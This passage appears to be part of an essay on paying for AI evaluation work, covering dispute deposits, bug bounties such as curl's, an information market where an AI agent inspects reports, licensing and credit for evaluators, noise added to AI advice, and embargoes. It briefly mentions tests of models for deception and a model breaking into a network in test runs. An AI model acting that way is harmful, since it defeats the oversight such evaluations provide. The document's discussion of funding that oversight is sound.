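A refundable deposit discourages disputes from people who haven't done the work. Suppose people pay a $130 deposit for each AI answer they dispute, and get it back plus $380 if the dispute proves right. The person who disputes all 100 answers now loses $250 overall, while the honest tester makes $650 after paying for the tests.

A deposit could also have helped with the false reports that led curl to end its bounty. If, as in the earlier figures, one AI-written report in a hundred earns $1,150 and each costs $1 to produce, an $11 deposit is enough to make sending them unprofitable. A researcher who is right half the time would lose only $5.50 per report on average in forfeited deposits.

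But an $11 deposit wouldn't cover the maintainers' costs. If checking a report costs $300 and the project sets the deposit at that amount, the researcher who is right half the time still earns an average of $425 per report. A researcher who is right 15% of the time, about the usual share at curl, would lose an average of about $83 per report. Many useful reports come from people like this, and some of them couldn't afford a $300 deposit. Any payment can also reveal the identity of an insider who wants to stay anonymous.

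Reputation rules, like those that Node.js and GitHub introduced, burden newcomers but not established researchers. Someone could also earn a good score with easy AI-assisted findings and then submit worse reports.

| Method | Effect on made-up reports | Burden on newcomers | Helps when most reports are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small deposit | Discourages them | Low | No |
| Large deposit | Discourages them and pays for checking | High | Partly, through the fees it raises |
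| Reputation rule | Keeps out senders without a record | High | No |
| Paid checking | Does not reduce them, but pays for the work | None | Yes |

When there are too many real reports, as at curl by spring 2026, only more checking capacity helps. The 20% share that the Internet Bug Bounty gave projects was far too small to pay for that capacity. On a $1,500 award, the share is $300, which is enough to check only one report, and curl checks almost seven for each real vulnerability. A fund for reports about AI systems could pay for every careful check, including those that reject a report.

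Bounties also pay nothing for a thorough search that finds no fault, though that result would be valuable to an overseer deciding whether to allow a chatbot in hospitals. Fees for completed work, like those in the pooled fund, pay for such searches, while bounties are better suited to unusual faults that nobody thought to include in a contract.

### Letting AI inspect evidence before buying it

Evidence is hard to sell because buyers can't judge it until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) call this the buyer's inspection paradox and describe a possible solution, the *Information Bazaar*. The buyer sends an AI agent to read the full report and decide whether it is worth its price. The buyer sees the report only if the agent buys it.

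An insurer could use such an agent to search dozens of confidential test reports for the two or three that apply to a particular client. The evaluators could let the agent read every report without giving the findings away, so it would help them sell their work.

But inspecting a report doesn't reveal what its seller left out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an abstract example that can be applied to an AI test. Suppose a buyer thinks a serious incident involving a chatbot has a 10% chance. A test result raises that estimate to 40%, but learning that the tester had switched off the chatbot's safeguards would lower it to 20%. Under the paper's formula for the value of information after inspection, the result is worth 0.31 alone and 0.04 with its context, so a seller who knows both earns about seven times as much by hiding the context.

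The proposed fix is *recursive inspection*. Before the agent buys a report, other sellers can offer it information about that report, such as the missing condition about safeguards. The agent can then ask for information about those offers too, down to a fixed depth. It must also remember what it bought. In the paper's example, one seller warns that legumes are toxic, another warns that rice is unhealthy, and a third offers the fact that boiling legumes removes the toxins. If the agent uses the fact about boiling only to decide which warnings to buy and then forgets it, the buyer will eat rice and never consider boiling the legumes.

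Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer should prefer this method to any other that relies only on purchased information. They have also built a working server for it. The proof doesn't show that enough sellers would take part, and the original tester may be the only person who can supply the missing context. The method also doesn't stop a buyer from publishing a finding after the purchase, so it suits evidence that a client wants for a particular decision and has promised to keep confidential.

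### Licences, credit and opt-outs

Published findings need a different remedy, since anyone can already read them. An AI company could pay for a licence to use them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with the newspaper's owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. An evaluator that publishes ten technical reports a year has much less to bargain with.

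In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) examine payments for material used to train AI models. They find that creators earn too little when AI companies can use the material for free, and also when each creator has a strong legal right to charge for it. One reason for the second result is that a few powerful AI companies can hold prices down. Another is that creators' work overlaps, so each sale also gives the buyer part of what other creators offer.

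For example, suppose two laboratories publish similar tests of a chatbot. Either report alone is worth $100 to an AI company, and both together are worth $110. If the company can count on getting one report, it will pay only $10 for the other. The laboratories could therefore end up with only $10 each if they negotiate separately, but they can ask for up to $110 in total if they negotiate together.

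Dai and colleagues also find an "originality penalty". AI companies prefer typical material, so the market discourages unusual work more than ordinary work, compared with what would be best for society. In AI oversight, this penalty might fall hardest on a laboratory with the only test for a rare form of deception. Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that negotiates for all creators and divides the money according to what each contributes to society. This restores efficiency in the model, but only because the intermediary has full information. A real intermediary would have to estimate the value of the deception test, possibly before anyone knew whether the danger was real.

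The law limits licensing too. US courts have disagreed about training on copyrighted books. Dai and colleagues describe two similar cases, one in which a judge allowed Anthropic to train on books it had bought but not on pirated copies, and another in which a different judge sided with Meta even though its copies were pirated. US copyright also protects the wording of an evaluator's report but not the facts in it, so a chatbot can state in its own words that a model broke into a network in 12 of 12 runs, even if its developer has no licence for the report.

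Credit is cheaper to provide and may be worth more to evaluators funded by grants. Few people click on the links in AI answers, so a link earns an evaluator little advertising income. But AI companies could tell each evaluator how often their systems used its findings, and the evaluator could show these figures to funders. An outside party would need to check the figures, because an AI company could inflate them for evaluators that assess its models favorably.

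An independent evaluator that blocks AI systems from reading its reports gains some bargaining power, but it can harm oversight. An official who asks a chatbot about a model may then get an answer based mainly on the developer's own system card. The evaluator might keep a few more readers, while the official hears less about its criticisms. An evaluator whose purpose is to inform the public will usually do better to let AI systems read its reports and insist on credit.

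### Blurring and delaying the aggregate

The most drastic remedy is to make AI answers less useful. Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately adding random noise to AI advice so that people keep learning for themselves. If the advice has precision τ and the noise has precision κ, the user receives advice with precision

1 / (1/τ + 1/κ)

To reduce the precision of the advice from 3 to 1, for example, a regulator would require added noise with a precision of 1.5. The best policy among those that eventually settle on a fixed level of noise has two phases. The regulator first withholds the advice completely until general knowledge has recovered, then permits it up to a permanent limit on accuracy. If general knowledge is already high enough, the regulator can skip the first phase.

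Limiting the precision of AI advice makes it less useful to today's users. In the earlier example, advice of precision 3 raised a person's chance of a right judgment from 68% to 95%. Under a limit of 1, the chance is 84% if the person makes no extra effort, so a hospital choosing an AI tool would make 11 more mistakes in every 100 such judgments. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so their comparison gives no weight to losses during any temporary ban, including harm to patients.

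Blurring might also be impossible to enforce. Users could switch to a system without the noise, including one that runs on their own computers. If each answer contained fresh noise, they could ask the same question many times and average the results.

In the learning model, only advice tailored to one user's situation does harm, so there is no reason to make summaries of published audits less precise. The audience model somewhat supports limiting summaries, but paying sources directly would protect their income without misinforming anyone.

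Under an embargo, an evaluator gives its findings to subscribers first and releases them to everyone else, including AI systems, after a set time. This delays AI summaries of the findings without making them less accurate. The delay has to be short in AI because leading laboratories release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

Suppose the value of the earlier test, which costs $200,000 and is worth $5,000 to each of 100 companies, is spread evenly over 60 days. A subscriber will pay only for the value it gets before the free release. If all 100 companies subscribe, a 24-day embargo covers the cost. If only 50 do, the embargo has to last 48 days, and the other 50 get the result after it has lost four fifths of its value. Each of them is still $1,000 better off than if the test had not been run, but loses $4,000 if a grant would have paid for it anyway.

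Even a 24-day delay could be too long for a warning about a serious danger. An evaluator could exempt such warnings and tell regulators and affected companies at once, though these may be the findings that subscribers most want to see early. Security researchers also often delay publication, but they do so to protect users by giving developers time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. Delaying a warning to sell early access leaves everyone who hasn't paid exposed for longer.
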